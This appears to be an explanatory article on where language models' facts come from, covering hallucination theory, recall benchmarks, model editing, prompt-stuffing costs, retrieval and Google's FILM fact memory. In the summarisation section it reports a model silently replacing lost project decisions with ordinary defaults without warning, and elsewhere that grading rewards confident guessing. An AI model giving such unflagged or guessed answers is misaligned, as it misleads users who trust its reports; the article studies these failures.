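# Fact memories and external knowledge stores for language models, and the limits of putting facts in the prompt

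## Where do a language model's facts come from, and why are some wrong?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. Given the words "Charles Darwin was born in", it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. On its own, a model gets its facts from its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers set during training, and some of those facts come out wrong. Researchers have tried to fix this by supplying facts from outside, either as text in the model's input or in a separate store that the model reads while it writes. A fact memory is such a store, built so that the model's own computation can search it.

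Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and how a word is split can affect a model's answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model that first spelled the word out letter by letter correctly answered 1.

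Training has two stages. In pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. This objective does not measure truth. "Darwin was born in England" becomes probable because people wrote it often. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings of answers to adjust the weights further, so that the model behaves like an assistant rather than just continuing text.

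### Attention, keys and values

Most current language models are transformers, a design built around an operation named attention. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for it, arranged so that similar things lie close together: "Darwin" nearer to "Wallace" than to "teapot". The vectors then pass through many layers. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones. The query is the vector that asks, the key is the vector that a query is compared with, and the value is the vector that comes back. For a token with query $q$, looking over tokens with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the layer computes

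$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The product $q \cdot k_i$ is large when query and key point the same way, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is a blend of the values in those proportions. At the last word of "Charles Darwin was born in", the heaviest weights might fall on "Darwin" and "born", and later layers work on the blend.

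Attention returns a weighted mixture of information from the tokens in the text, rather than a single entry, as a dictionary lookup would. The weights always add up to the same total, so any weight given to an added token leaves less for the others.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes a query, key and value only for the newest token. The cache saves a lot of computation, but it uses more memory with every token, which is one reason long prompts are expensive.

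### One fact, two ways of keeping it

A fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom). A knowledge base is a large collection of such facts. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a well-known public one. Each fact in it has a definite place, where an editor can read, correct or delete it.

A language model's weights have no separate place for facts. What the model can recall from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge, and it is spread across numbers that are also used for grammar, style and arithmetic. The practical way to find out whether a model has stored a fact is to ask it. *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Pinter and Elhadad, 2023) describes an early large attempt from 2019, in which researchers turned 51,000 triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model of that time ranked the right answer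 first about 26.5% of the time. Later work found that the result did not hold up when the answer was several tokens long or the question was reworded, so even this figure overstated what the model could recall.

### Why weights produce errors

A factual error is a statement in generated text that is false about the world. Many papers call this a "hallucination", though some authors also use that word for answers that contradict the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the true date is in autumn.

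Birthdays are a good place to start because they follow no pattern. A model can work out the spelling or grammar of a new sentence from other sentences, but no amount of other people's birthdays will yield this one. Kalai and colleagues make the point precise by comparing generation with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half drawn at random from the possible errors, and use the model as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

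$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is how often the judge is mistaken. The ratio of valid to erroneous statements, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is tiny for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers for each right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text at that threshold. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that has learned the statistics of its text well but cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must produce false ones.

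How many depends on how rare the facts are. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, and sr is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. For birthdays the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, then, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, or more.

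The theorem rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. When many items in a sample have appeared exactly once, many others have not appeared at all. The number of birthdays seen once can therefore be used to estimate how many were never seen. The theorem does not depend on the model forgetting what it has read only once.

The theorem has two limits that matter for remedies. First, it covers only pretrained models whose probabilities match their text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked answers up in a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would make no factual errors. Second, it assumes clean training data. Real text repeats popular mistakes, and if most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California (Pinter and Elhadad's example; it is Sacramento), a well-trained model will tend to write that too. Experiments that Pinter and Elhadad survey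 agree with the general picture, showing that a model's chance of answering a question depends on how often the relevant information appeared in pretraining.

Other facts were right when training ended and have changed since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has knowledge up to April 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. If a country changed its prime minister in May, the model's weights will still make the old one the likelier answer until someone retrains or edits them.

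A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so every correct prediction must come from memory. Memorisation rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, from made-up facts, was about 2 bits. At those rates a model with 8 billion parameters holds between 2 and 3.6 gigabytes, and not all of that can go to facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata's facts would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. These numbers are rough. Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their rate to models hundreds of times larger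 is a guess, though a reasonable one.

A model can get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a test without web search. Wikipedia supports every answer, so models have probably seen the facts during training, yet the test is made up of questions they struggle with.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent facts they lack because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, so a model tuned for high scores should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer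 loses 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models built from their ratings (programs that score answers during post-training) learn this preference. This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment, and developers can resist the incentive, since some models decline to answer far more often than others.

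### Measuring recall without search

Testers measure a model's parametric knowledge by turning off search and asking questions with short, checkable answers. *SimpleQA Verified*, by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025), has 1,000 such questions, drawn from the 4,326 in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. A typical one is which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst). SimpleQA covered topics unevenly, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The Google researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, checked answers against conflicting sources and set acceptable ranges for numbers. They also favored keeping questions that three leading models had all missed, so a score of 55% does not mean that a chatbot is wrong nearly half the time in ordinary use.

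A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 52.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, against GPT-5's 94.6%, but 54.1% of the answers it gave were right, about the same share as GPT-5's. Per hundred questions, Claude Opus 4 gave about 16 false answers and GPT-5 gave about 44. Which of the two is "more factual" depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the person asking.

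Recall then improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, and that errors on FACTS Parametric fell by 35% between the same two models. The research organisation Epoch AI also runs SimpleQA Verified, and in August 2026 it began telling models to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* attributes the change to differences in how often models declined to answer: without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch's newer scores therefore better measure what the weights hold, but they reveal less about how many errors a user would meet.

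A different recall test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers the models of late 2026, with questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, with the rest declined or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. The rate measures how readily a model declines to answer, so the tiny LFM3-1.7B can come third, at 8%, even though a model of that size is very unlikely to have wide knowledge.

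That readiness to guess can fall without any loss of recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing is largely a trained habit. But a model that gives no answer instead of a false one still leaves the user without the fact.

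### Correcting the weights one fact at a time

Model editing is meant to correct wrong facts stored in a model's weights. An editing method changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, ideally however the question is worded, while its other answers stay the same. Pinter and Elhadad argue that editing cannot work as a way to keep a model's facts correct.

Part of their argument is that there are too many facts to edit. Wikidata held 107,323,022 items on 17 October 2023, and each item, a thing or concept such as Darwin, can carry many facts. Facts about politics, sport and economics also change daily, faster than anyone could edit them. An editor who fixes only the important facts has to decide which those are, and that choice introduces its own bias.

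The other part applies even to a single edit. An edit that records Jack Depp as the son of Johnny Depp should also record him as the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Pinter and Elhadad cite experiments in which existing editing methods failed to make such related changes, and theoretical results showing that consistent updating is computationally hard in general. Edits can also change facts that nobody meant to touch. Obscure facts are most at risk, because they are easier to overwrite than popular ones and testers are less likely to check them afterwards. Earlier work on editing had warned that the harm can build up over many successive edits.

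Scale is a strong argument against using editing for general upkeep, but a weak one against a developer using it to fix forty known mistakes. The argument from consequences is harder to answer. It also applies to databases to some extent, since adding the row about Jack Depp's father does not by itself add the row about his sister. But in a database, an editor can find the affected rows, change them and see that nothing else changed.

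Pinter and Elhadad would therefore keep facts outside the weights, and the recall tests give this some support. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as search, scores on SimpleQA Verified became nearly perfect, so the models could answer such questions correctly once they had the right fact. A fact can be stored in the weights, with the problems described above, in the prompt, as text the model reads along with the question, or in a separate store, which might hold documents, triples or vectors. An editor can update a separate store without retraining the model, but it is then not always clear whether a statement came from the store or from the weights.

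## Why does putting facts in the prompt stop scaling?

The prompt is the easiest of these places to put facts. A developer writes them above the question, and any model can read them without further training. The developer can include every fact the model might need in every prompt, but as the collection grows, this becomes too expensive and the facts no longer fit. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) mostly avoids these problems by using a search program to find the few passages that best match the question and adding only those. However, its answers depend on what the search finds and how well the model uses it.

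### The arithmetic of a prompt full of facts

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) wrote facts about drugs as single sentences and found that each took about 27 tokens. At that rate, 7,000 facts take 189,000 tokens, nearly filling a 200,000-token window, and a million-token window holds about 36,000 facts. A million facts would take 27 million tokens, and just one fact for each of Wikidata's 107 million items would take about 2.9 billion.

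Two of the strongest current models have context windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives 1 million for Anthropic's model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, gives 1,050,000 for OpenAI's, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That is room for about 34,000 facts. Each company's models split text into tokens differently, so these counts are approximate.

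The model must take in the whole list for every question, and the developer pays by the token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million input tokens cost \$8. Providers charge much less if they can reuse the key-value cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, gives \$0.20 per million tokens for such reuse, a fortieth of the full price. The facts alone then cost, per question:

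| Facts in the prompt | Tokens | Full price | Price when cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27,000 | \$0.22 | \$0.005 |
| 7,000 | 189,000 | \$1.51 | \$0.04 |
| 36,000 | 972,000 | \$7.78 | \$0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 million | \$216 (does not fit) | \$5.40 (does not fit) |

Storing a prompt in the cache costs extra. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to keep a prompt for five minutes and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour. At those ratios, the five-minute cache saves money from the second question and the one-hour cache from the third. If the list changes before the next question arrives, sending it without caching is cheaper.

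OpenAI charges double for all the input in a GPT-6.2 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to TrustList. That threshold is about 10,000 facts, so a list of 10,000 costs \$2.16 per question and a list of 10,100 costs \$4.36. The surcharge is a commercial decision, and other companies price differently. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced one rate per token at any length for those two models. Small models are also far cheaper. In September 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at \$0.10 per million input tokens, so 7,000 facts would cost about two cents even without caching.

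Writing all the facts into the prompt is affordable when there are a few thousand and they rarely change. A request containing a million facts would be too large to be accepted, whatever the price.

### Which costs grow with the square of the length

Each time an attention layer computes its weights for a prompt of $N$ tokens, it makes about $N^2/2$ comparisons between queries and keys. A prompt of 189,000 tokens needs about 18 billion comparisons. A prompt of 972,000 tokens is about five times as long but needs 472 billion, about 26 times as many.

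The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to length, since it handles each token separately. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLAM*, give the two parts for a single layer as

$$\text{time} \sim N^2 D + N D^2$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors that stand for the tokens. The formula leaves out constant factors. With those included, and with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the squared part overtakes the other at somewhere around 50,000 tokens in a standard transformer. Well below that length, doubling the prompt roughly doubles the work, and well above it the work nearly quadruples. The user notices this as a wait before the first word of the answer. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *CacheClip*, cite a measurement of over 20 seconds for 200,000 tokens, with a 14-billion-parameter model on an A100, a high-end graphics processor of 2020, serving a single user.

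Memory use also grows with the square of the prompt's length, as Wang and colleagues say, if the program stores every score. For 200,000 tokens, a full table of scores has 40 billion entries, or 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a layer computes many such tables. Modern attention code avoids storing them. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through the keys in blocks, keeps running totals for the top and bottom of the softmax fraction, and discards each block's scores after adding them in. It produces the same result as storing the full table.

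The key-value cache remains in memory, and although it grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, each token uses a lot of space. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each token takes up 128 kilobytes. A 27-token fact, about 55 characters of text, therefore takes up roughly 3.5 megabytes, and a thousand such facts take up 3.5 gigabytes.

With caching, the model doesn't have to process the same list again, but it must still compare every new token of its answer with every cached key. When an editor corrects a fact, the software also has to recompute the keys and values for everything from that point on. Correcting the first of 7,000 facts therefore means recomputing the whole list. Developers who can tell which facts are likely to change can reduce this work by putting them last.

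### How many facts a model can find in its prompt

Zahn and Chana expected recall to get worse as the prompt held more facts. They made up facts, such as that compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017 with a certain strength, and put between 10 and 10,000 of them in the prompt. Then they asked for individual values and counted an answer as right only if the number matched exactly. For the larger lists, they asked 30 questions in each of five runs.

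Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with a 200,000-token window, answered almost every question correctly up to 7,000 facts. Its average was 99% at 3,000 and at 5,000 facts, because one of the five runs had one wrong answer. At 7,000 facts it made no errors on 150 questions, so there was no sign of a decline, though the true error rate could still be as high as 2%. Accuracy was still 100% at 7,200 facts but fell to zero by 7,400 because the prompt no longer fit in the window. At 8,000 facts the service rejected the request.

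OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored zero in all five runs at 3,000 facts. At 1,000 facts, which took up only 27,000 tokens, it scored 93% in one run and zero in the other four. A gradual decline in recall would not produce such a split, and Zahn and Chana suggest a length limit or systematic refusals as possible causes. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many facts GPT-4o can use.

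The questions were also about as easy as they could be. Each named the exact drug, target and type of measurement, and exactly one fact in the list matched, so a simple text search could have found the answer. Users more often ask for a fact indirectly, using different words from the list, or need several facts at once.

Zahn and Chana tested that last case with 19 questions over a list of 500 facts. One question asks how strongly a drug acts but identifies the drug only as the one that inhibits two named proteins, so the model has to work out which drug it is before looking up its strength. With all 500 facts in the prompt, the model answered 6 of the 19 questions correctly, or 31.6%. So a model can fail to combine two facts from a list even when the list fills less than a tenth of its context window and the model can recite any single fact from it.

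Knowledge Objects, the method that Zahn and Chana propose, did better on the same questions. It stores each fact in an ordinary database, under a key computed from the fact's subject and relation. A small model turns the question into a subject and relation, the database returns the fact, and a larger model writes the answer from a prompt of about 300 tokens. The method got 15 of the 19 questions right, or 78.9%. However, the comparison favours it because the system first split each question into its two steps. A fairer baseline would have given the model the full list and an instruction to work step by step. Nineteen questions is also a very small sample.

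On single facts, Knowledge Objects scored 100% at every size, and so did plain RAG with a small, freely available embedding model that fetched five facts per question. Ordinary search was enough to get past the context window limit, so the main reason to use exact database keys is to handle collections of nearly identical facts. But exact keys can fail when a question phrases the relation in an unusual way. In a fifth of such cases, the small model produced a key that matched nothing.

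### What summarising does to a list of facts

A long-running assistant eventually fills its context window, and the usual response is to have a model summarise the earlier text and continue from the summary. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked it for 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 12.

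The study's best-known figure, the 60% loss, is probably too low. Three thousand characters can hold only about 54 of the original sentences, or fewer than 3%, so it is hard to see how a summary could preserve 40%. The 60% figure also comes from a single run. When Zahn and Chana repeated the experiment with milder compression, the same model answered 25% of questions correctly after the text was cut to half its length and none after it was cut to a fifth. Claude Opus did best of the four models they tried, with 80% correct at half length and 15% at a tenth. Even a better summary won't preserve arbitrary numbers in a text a tenth as long, because the numbers follow no pattern.

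In a second test, Zahn and Chana scattered 20 decisions through an 88-turn conversation about a software project, such as a retry limit of 7 where 3 would be normal. After one summary, 91% of the decisions survived. After that summary was itself summarized, 62% survived, and after a third round, 46%. This time the model used the usual defaults without warning that anything was missing. That is more dangerous than admitting a gap, because a default looks reasonable to anyone who does not remember the decision.

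Larger context windows delay the need to summarise, but they make each question more expensive. Zahn and Chana estimate that putting 7,000 facts in the prompt costs \$0.57 per question, 252 times the \$0.002 of their own database method. The \$0.57 matches a price of \$3 per million tokens with no caching. If the list stayed unchanged and the provider gave the discount that Fable 5.2 now has, the prompt would cost a little over one cent, about six times as much as the database. Zahn and Chana also argue that companies that charge by the token have little reason to offer a cheaper kind of memory, but the steep discounts on cached input suggest that competition gives them one.

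### Longer prompts and worse answers

Other studies have found that accuracy falls as prompts grow. The classic study, *Lost in the Middle* by Liu and colleagues, tested models from 2023 and found that they did best when the passage containing the answer was near the beginning or end of a set of irrelevant passages, and worst when it was in the middle. Zahn and Chana found no such effect, and they attribute the difference to the material, since the older study used loosely relevant passages and theirs used facts with unique names. That can explain only part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues also asked models to look up random codes in a list, a task much like finding DRG-0042, and several models failed when the code was in the middle. An early Claude model was nearly perfect on the same task. Differences between models and progress since 2023 must account for much of the gap.

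One reason to expect trouble is the softmax function. Suppose the token carrying the answer gets a score of 6 and every other token gets 0. Among 1,000 other tokens, the answer receives 29% of the attention weight. Among 10,000 it receives 4%, and among 100,000 only 0.4%. To keep its 29% in the longest prompt, it would need a score of about 10.6. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they attached a large set of facts directly to a model's attention layers. As the set grew, the facts risked drawing too much attention away from the question. Sonnet 4.5's performance shows that a well-trained model can score the answer far enough above the other tokens, at least when the question contains the same rare name as the fact.

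Long prompts can hurt performance even without dilution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues padded the prompts for mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks and tested five models on them. They checked that the models could still retrieve all the relevant text. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, depending on the model and task, at lengths well within the advertised context windows. It fell even when the padding was blank space, and even when they masked the padding so that no other text competed with the relevant tokens for attention.

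Asking GPT-4o to repeat the relevant evidence before solving the problem raised its score by up to 4% on a standard long-prompt test. The repetition puts a short copy of the evidence next to where the model uses it.

These findings are compatible with Sonnet 4.5's perfect recall, because reciting a value and working with it are different tasks. A test of recitation alone will overstate how many facts a prompt can usefully hold. The models that Du and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may lose less. But a March 2026 study got 6 right answers out of 19 from a prompt of roughly 13,500 tokens, which suggests that the problem persisted.

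### Retrieving a few passages instead

RAG keeps the prompt short however large the collection is. In the common form, a program cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When a question arrives, the program does the same for the question, finds the $k$ passages with the closest embeddings, and writes them into the prompt. The model's reading time then depends on $k$ and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Yang and colleagues put typical prompts at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, usually with ten or more passages.

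If the search misses the right passage, the model has to fall back on its weights or decline to answer. The obvious remedy is to fetch more passages. This helps the search, whose chance of including the right passage can only rise with $k$, but it can hurt the model, which has more text to sort through. For a question that one passage answers, and which the model cannot answer from its weights,

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{right passage is among the } k) \times P(\text{model uses it correctly} \mid \text{it is there})$$

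Suppose that going from 5 passages to 20 raises the first factor from 80% to 90% and lowers the second from 95% to 80%. Overall accuracy then drops from 76% to 72%, even though the search has improved.

Extra passages in RAG do more harm than blank space because the search program picks them for their resemblance to the question. If the question is when a company's current chief executive took office, the search may return the right announcement along with others about the previous chief executive, a rival firm and the finance director, all containing a name, a title and a date. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), Jin and colleagues found that for many models, answer quality rose and then fell as they added passages, and they traced much of the fall to passages that look relevant but lack the answer. A better search program does not necessarily fix this, since the wrong passages it returns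 may be the most convincing ones.

RAG handles some questions badly at any $k$. To count the drugs in a collection that act on a certain protein, a model needs every matching drug in its prompt, but a retriever that returns the ten closest passages gives no sign that there are forty such drugs. A database can count the entries directly if the facts are stored in a form it can count.

### Reusing passages the model has already read

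RAG systems retrieve popular passages repeatedly, and the model processes them from scratch each time. The caching that saves computation on a fixed list helps little here, because it can only reuse work on the opening text that a new prompt shares with an earlier one. Suppose one question retrieves passages A, B and C, in that order. If the next retrieves A, B and D, the software can reuse its work on A and B, but if it retrieves B, A and C, the software can't reuse any of its work on the passages.

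A riskier approach is to run each passage through the model once, by itself, save its keys and values, and join the saved pieces when a question calls for them. The model then has to process only the question. Yang and colleagues describe two ways this damages answers. First, transformers give unusually high attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever they are, and a prompt made of ten separately processed passages has ten such beginnings instead of the one the model was trained on. Second, each passage is processed without the ones before it. If passage A introduces Dr Okafor and passage B continues with "she resigned in May", B's keys and values were computed without the information that "she" is Dr Okafor.

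Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *KVFocus*, work out the size of this second error. For a token in a saved passage, the error in the output of the first attention layer is

$$e = \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{missing}} - \mu_{\text{visible}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of attention the token would have given the missing text. The two $\mu$ terms are the attention-weighted averages of the values in the missing text and in the text that was present. The error is large only if $\alpha$ is large and the two averages differ substantially. "She" meets both conditions, but most words in most passages don't.

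Engineers therefore recompute the saved values for a small share of the tokens and reuse the rest. Yang and colleagues use a much smaller model to choose which tokens to recompute, because they found that the last layers of the two models attend to similar tokens. They also start every passage with the same text and keep only one copy of it, so the prompt doesn't contain repeated beginnings. Their system processes prompts up to 1.92 times as fast. It keeps up to 94.8% of the original quality on tests of finding a planted item in a long text, and up to 85.0% on a broader set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues score each token by multiplying how far its saved value is from a fresh one by how much attention it gets from the end of the prompt, then recompute the tokens with the highest scores. On average across seven datasets and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the first word of the answer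 arrives 2.22 times as fast, and quality drops by 18%.

This is a poor trade-off for factual accuracy. Yang and colleagues give an example of how such a loss can cause a factual error. The tokenizer splits the number 5663623 into several tokens. If the software recomputes only some of them, the model may answer 566362, even though the search found the right passage and the passage contained the right number.

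Much of the difficulty arises because passages of ordinary prose depend on one another for their meaning. A triple such as (Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom) contains no pronouns like "she" and means the same thing whatever text surrounds it. A program can therefore process it once, on its own, and later replace it without changing its neighbours. Wang and colleagues use this property to take facts out of the prompt altogether.

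## What is a fact memory, and how does a model read from it?

A fact memory works much like attention, except that the keys and values come from a list of facts instead of the prompt. Each key represents what a fact is about, such as Darwin's birthplace, and its value represents the answer.

The Fact Injected Language Model (FILM), built at Google, is a good model to study because its facts come from a knowledge base and anyone can see which fact it looked up. *Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) described a first version. *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gave the model its present name and tested it further. FILM is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers and about 110 million weights outside its memories. It reads a passage with one name blanked out, or a question followed by a blank, and picks the entity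 (a person, place, organisation or other named thing) that belongs there, rather than writing text.

### What the store contains

FILM has two memories, one for entities and one for facts. The entity memory comes from an earlier Google model, Entities as Experts (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020), which gives each well-known entity its own vector. An ordinary transformer has to identify Charles Darwin from the words "Charles" and "Darwin", which also name a river and a city. Entities as Experts has a table of 1 million entity embeddings, each with 256 numbers. After its fourth layer, the model compares its vector for each name in the text with the table, blends the closest embeddings, and adds the blend to the text's vectors before the remaining eight layers run. "Charles Robert Darwin" and "the father of natural selection" can then lead to the same entry.

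The model learns which entry to use from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which show what a name refers to. When Févry and colleagues kept the table but removed this supervision, the model's accuracy at predicting blanked-out words fell from 56.9% to 46.9%, hardly better than that of a model with no memory in the middle of the network.

An entity embedding is not yet a fact. Everything the model has learned about Darwin sits in the same 256 numbers, so nobody can change his birthplace there and leave his profession alone. FILM's fact memory therefore has a separate entry for each combination of subject and relation. To make the key for (Charles Darwin, born in), the program takes the embedding $e_s$ of the subject and the embedding $r$ of the relation, joins them end to end, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix:

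$$k_j = W_k\,[e_s ; r]$$

The value is the set of objects that go with the key. For Darwin's birthplace, the set has one member, the United Kingdom. For (United Kingdom, has city), it has many, but FILM keeps at most 32, chosen at random if there are more. The entry then omits the country's other cities, even though the knowledge base lists them.

The facts come from Wikidata. Verga and colleagues kept those whose subject and object appear together at least ten times on Wikipedia pages, which left 1.54 million triples. They then added the reverse of each triple, so that the model can also go from the United Kingdom to Darwin, for a total of 3.08 million. Triples with the same subject and relation share a key, so the memory has about 1.7 million keys. The original 1.54 million triples would fill about 42 million tokens if each were written as a 27-token sentence, which is about forty times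 the largest context windows of today's leading models.

The two memories together hold about 720 million numbers, or 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A key takes up roughly 500 bytes, whereas a 27-token fact in the key-value cache of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 3.5 megabytes. The difference is partly because Llama is a much larger model, and partly because a prompt needs a key and a value for every token at every layer, while FILM needs one key per entry. FILM's values take no extra space because they are entity embeddings that the model already has.

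### Looking up one fact

Suppose the input is "Where was Charles Darwin born?" followed by a blank. The text passes through all 12 layers, with a visit to the entity memory after the fourth. FILM then takes the vectors at the first and last tokens of the blank, $h_{\text{start}}$ and $h_{\text{end}}$, and turns them into a query:

$$q = W_q\,[h_{\text{start}} ; h_{\text{end}}]$$

Each key's score is the product $q \cdot k_j$. One key, the "null" fact, stands for "nothing in the store fits". If (Darwin, born in) scores 4, null scores 1 and (Darwin, occupation) scores 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

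FILM keeps only the $k$ keys with the highest scores and blends their values into a single vector $f$:

$$f = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \beta_j v_j, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{t \in \text{top } k} \exp(q \cdot k_t)}$$

Verga and colleagues set $k$ to 1 in pretraining and found that other values made no significant difference later. With $k = 1$, the birthplace key gets all the weight, and $f$ is the embedding of the United Kingdom.

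If the value contains several objects, FILM has to decide how much of each to use. It computes a second query $z$ from the blank and uses it to weigh the objects:

$$v_j = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(z \cdot e_i)}{\sum_l \exp(z \cdot e_l)}$$

For a question about the British city that hosted the 2012 Olympics, the key (United Kingdom, has city) returns a list of cities. If London scores 3, Manchester 1 and Glasgow 0, London makes up 84% of the blend. The store supplies the candidates, and the choice among them depends on what the model has learned from text.

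The last step mixes the result of the lookup with the model's own guess. Let $c$ be the vector that FILM computes for the blank from the text alone, and $\lambda$ the weight of the null key. The mixture is

$$y = \lambda c + (1-\lambda) f$$

and FILM answers with the entity whose embedding has the highest product with $y$. Averaging the two vectors makes sense because training pushes $c$ towards the embedding of the right entity, and $f$ is made of entity embeddings.

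Suppose the text alone favours Australia, which has a city called Darwin, so that $c$ gives Australia a score of 5 and the United Kingdom 3. The retrieved vector $f$ gives them 2 and 6. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the United Kingdom gets $0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 6 = 5.85$ and Australia gets 2.15, so the model gives the answer stored in the memory. If the null key had a weight of 0.9 instead, Australia would come first, with 4.7 against 3.3. In this example, the stored answer scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below two thirds.

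A real lookup has to pick one key out of 1.7 million, so the right key needs a much higher score. If all the other keys scored 0, it would need a score of about 17 to receive 94% of the weight. The same dilution affects long prompts. Keeping only the top few keys reduces this dilution, because the others then contribute nothing to $f$, however many there are, but it does not help if the wrong key has the highest score.

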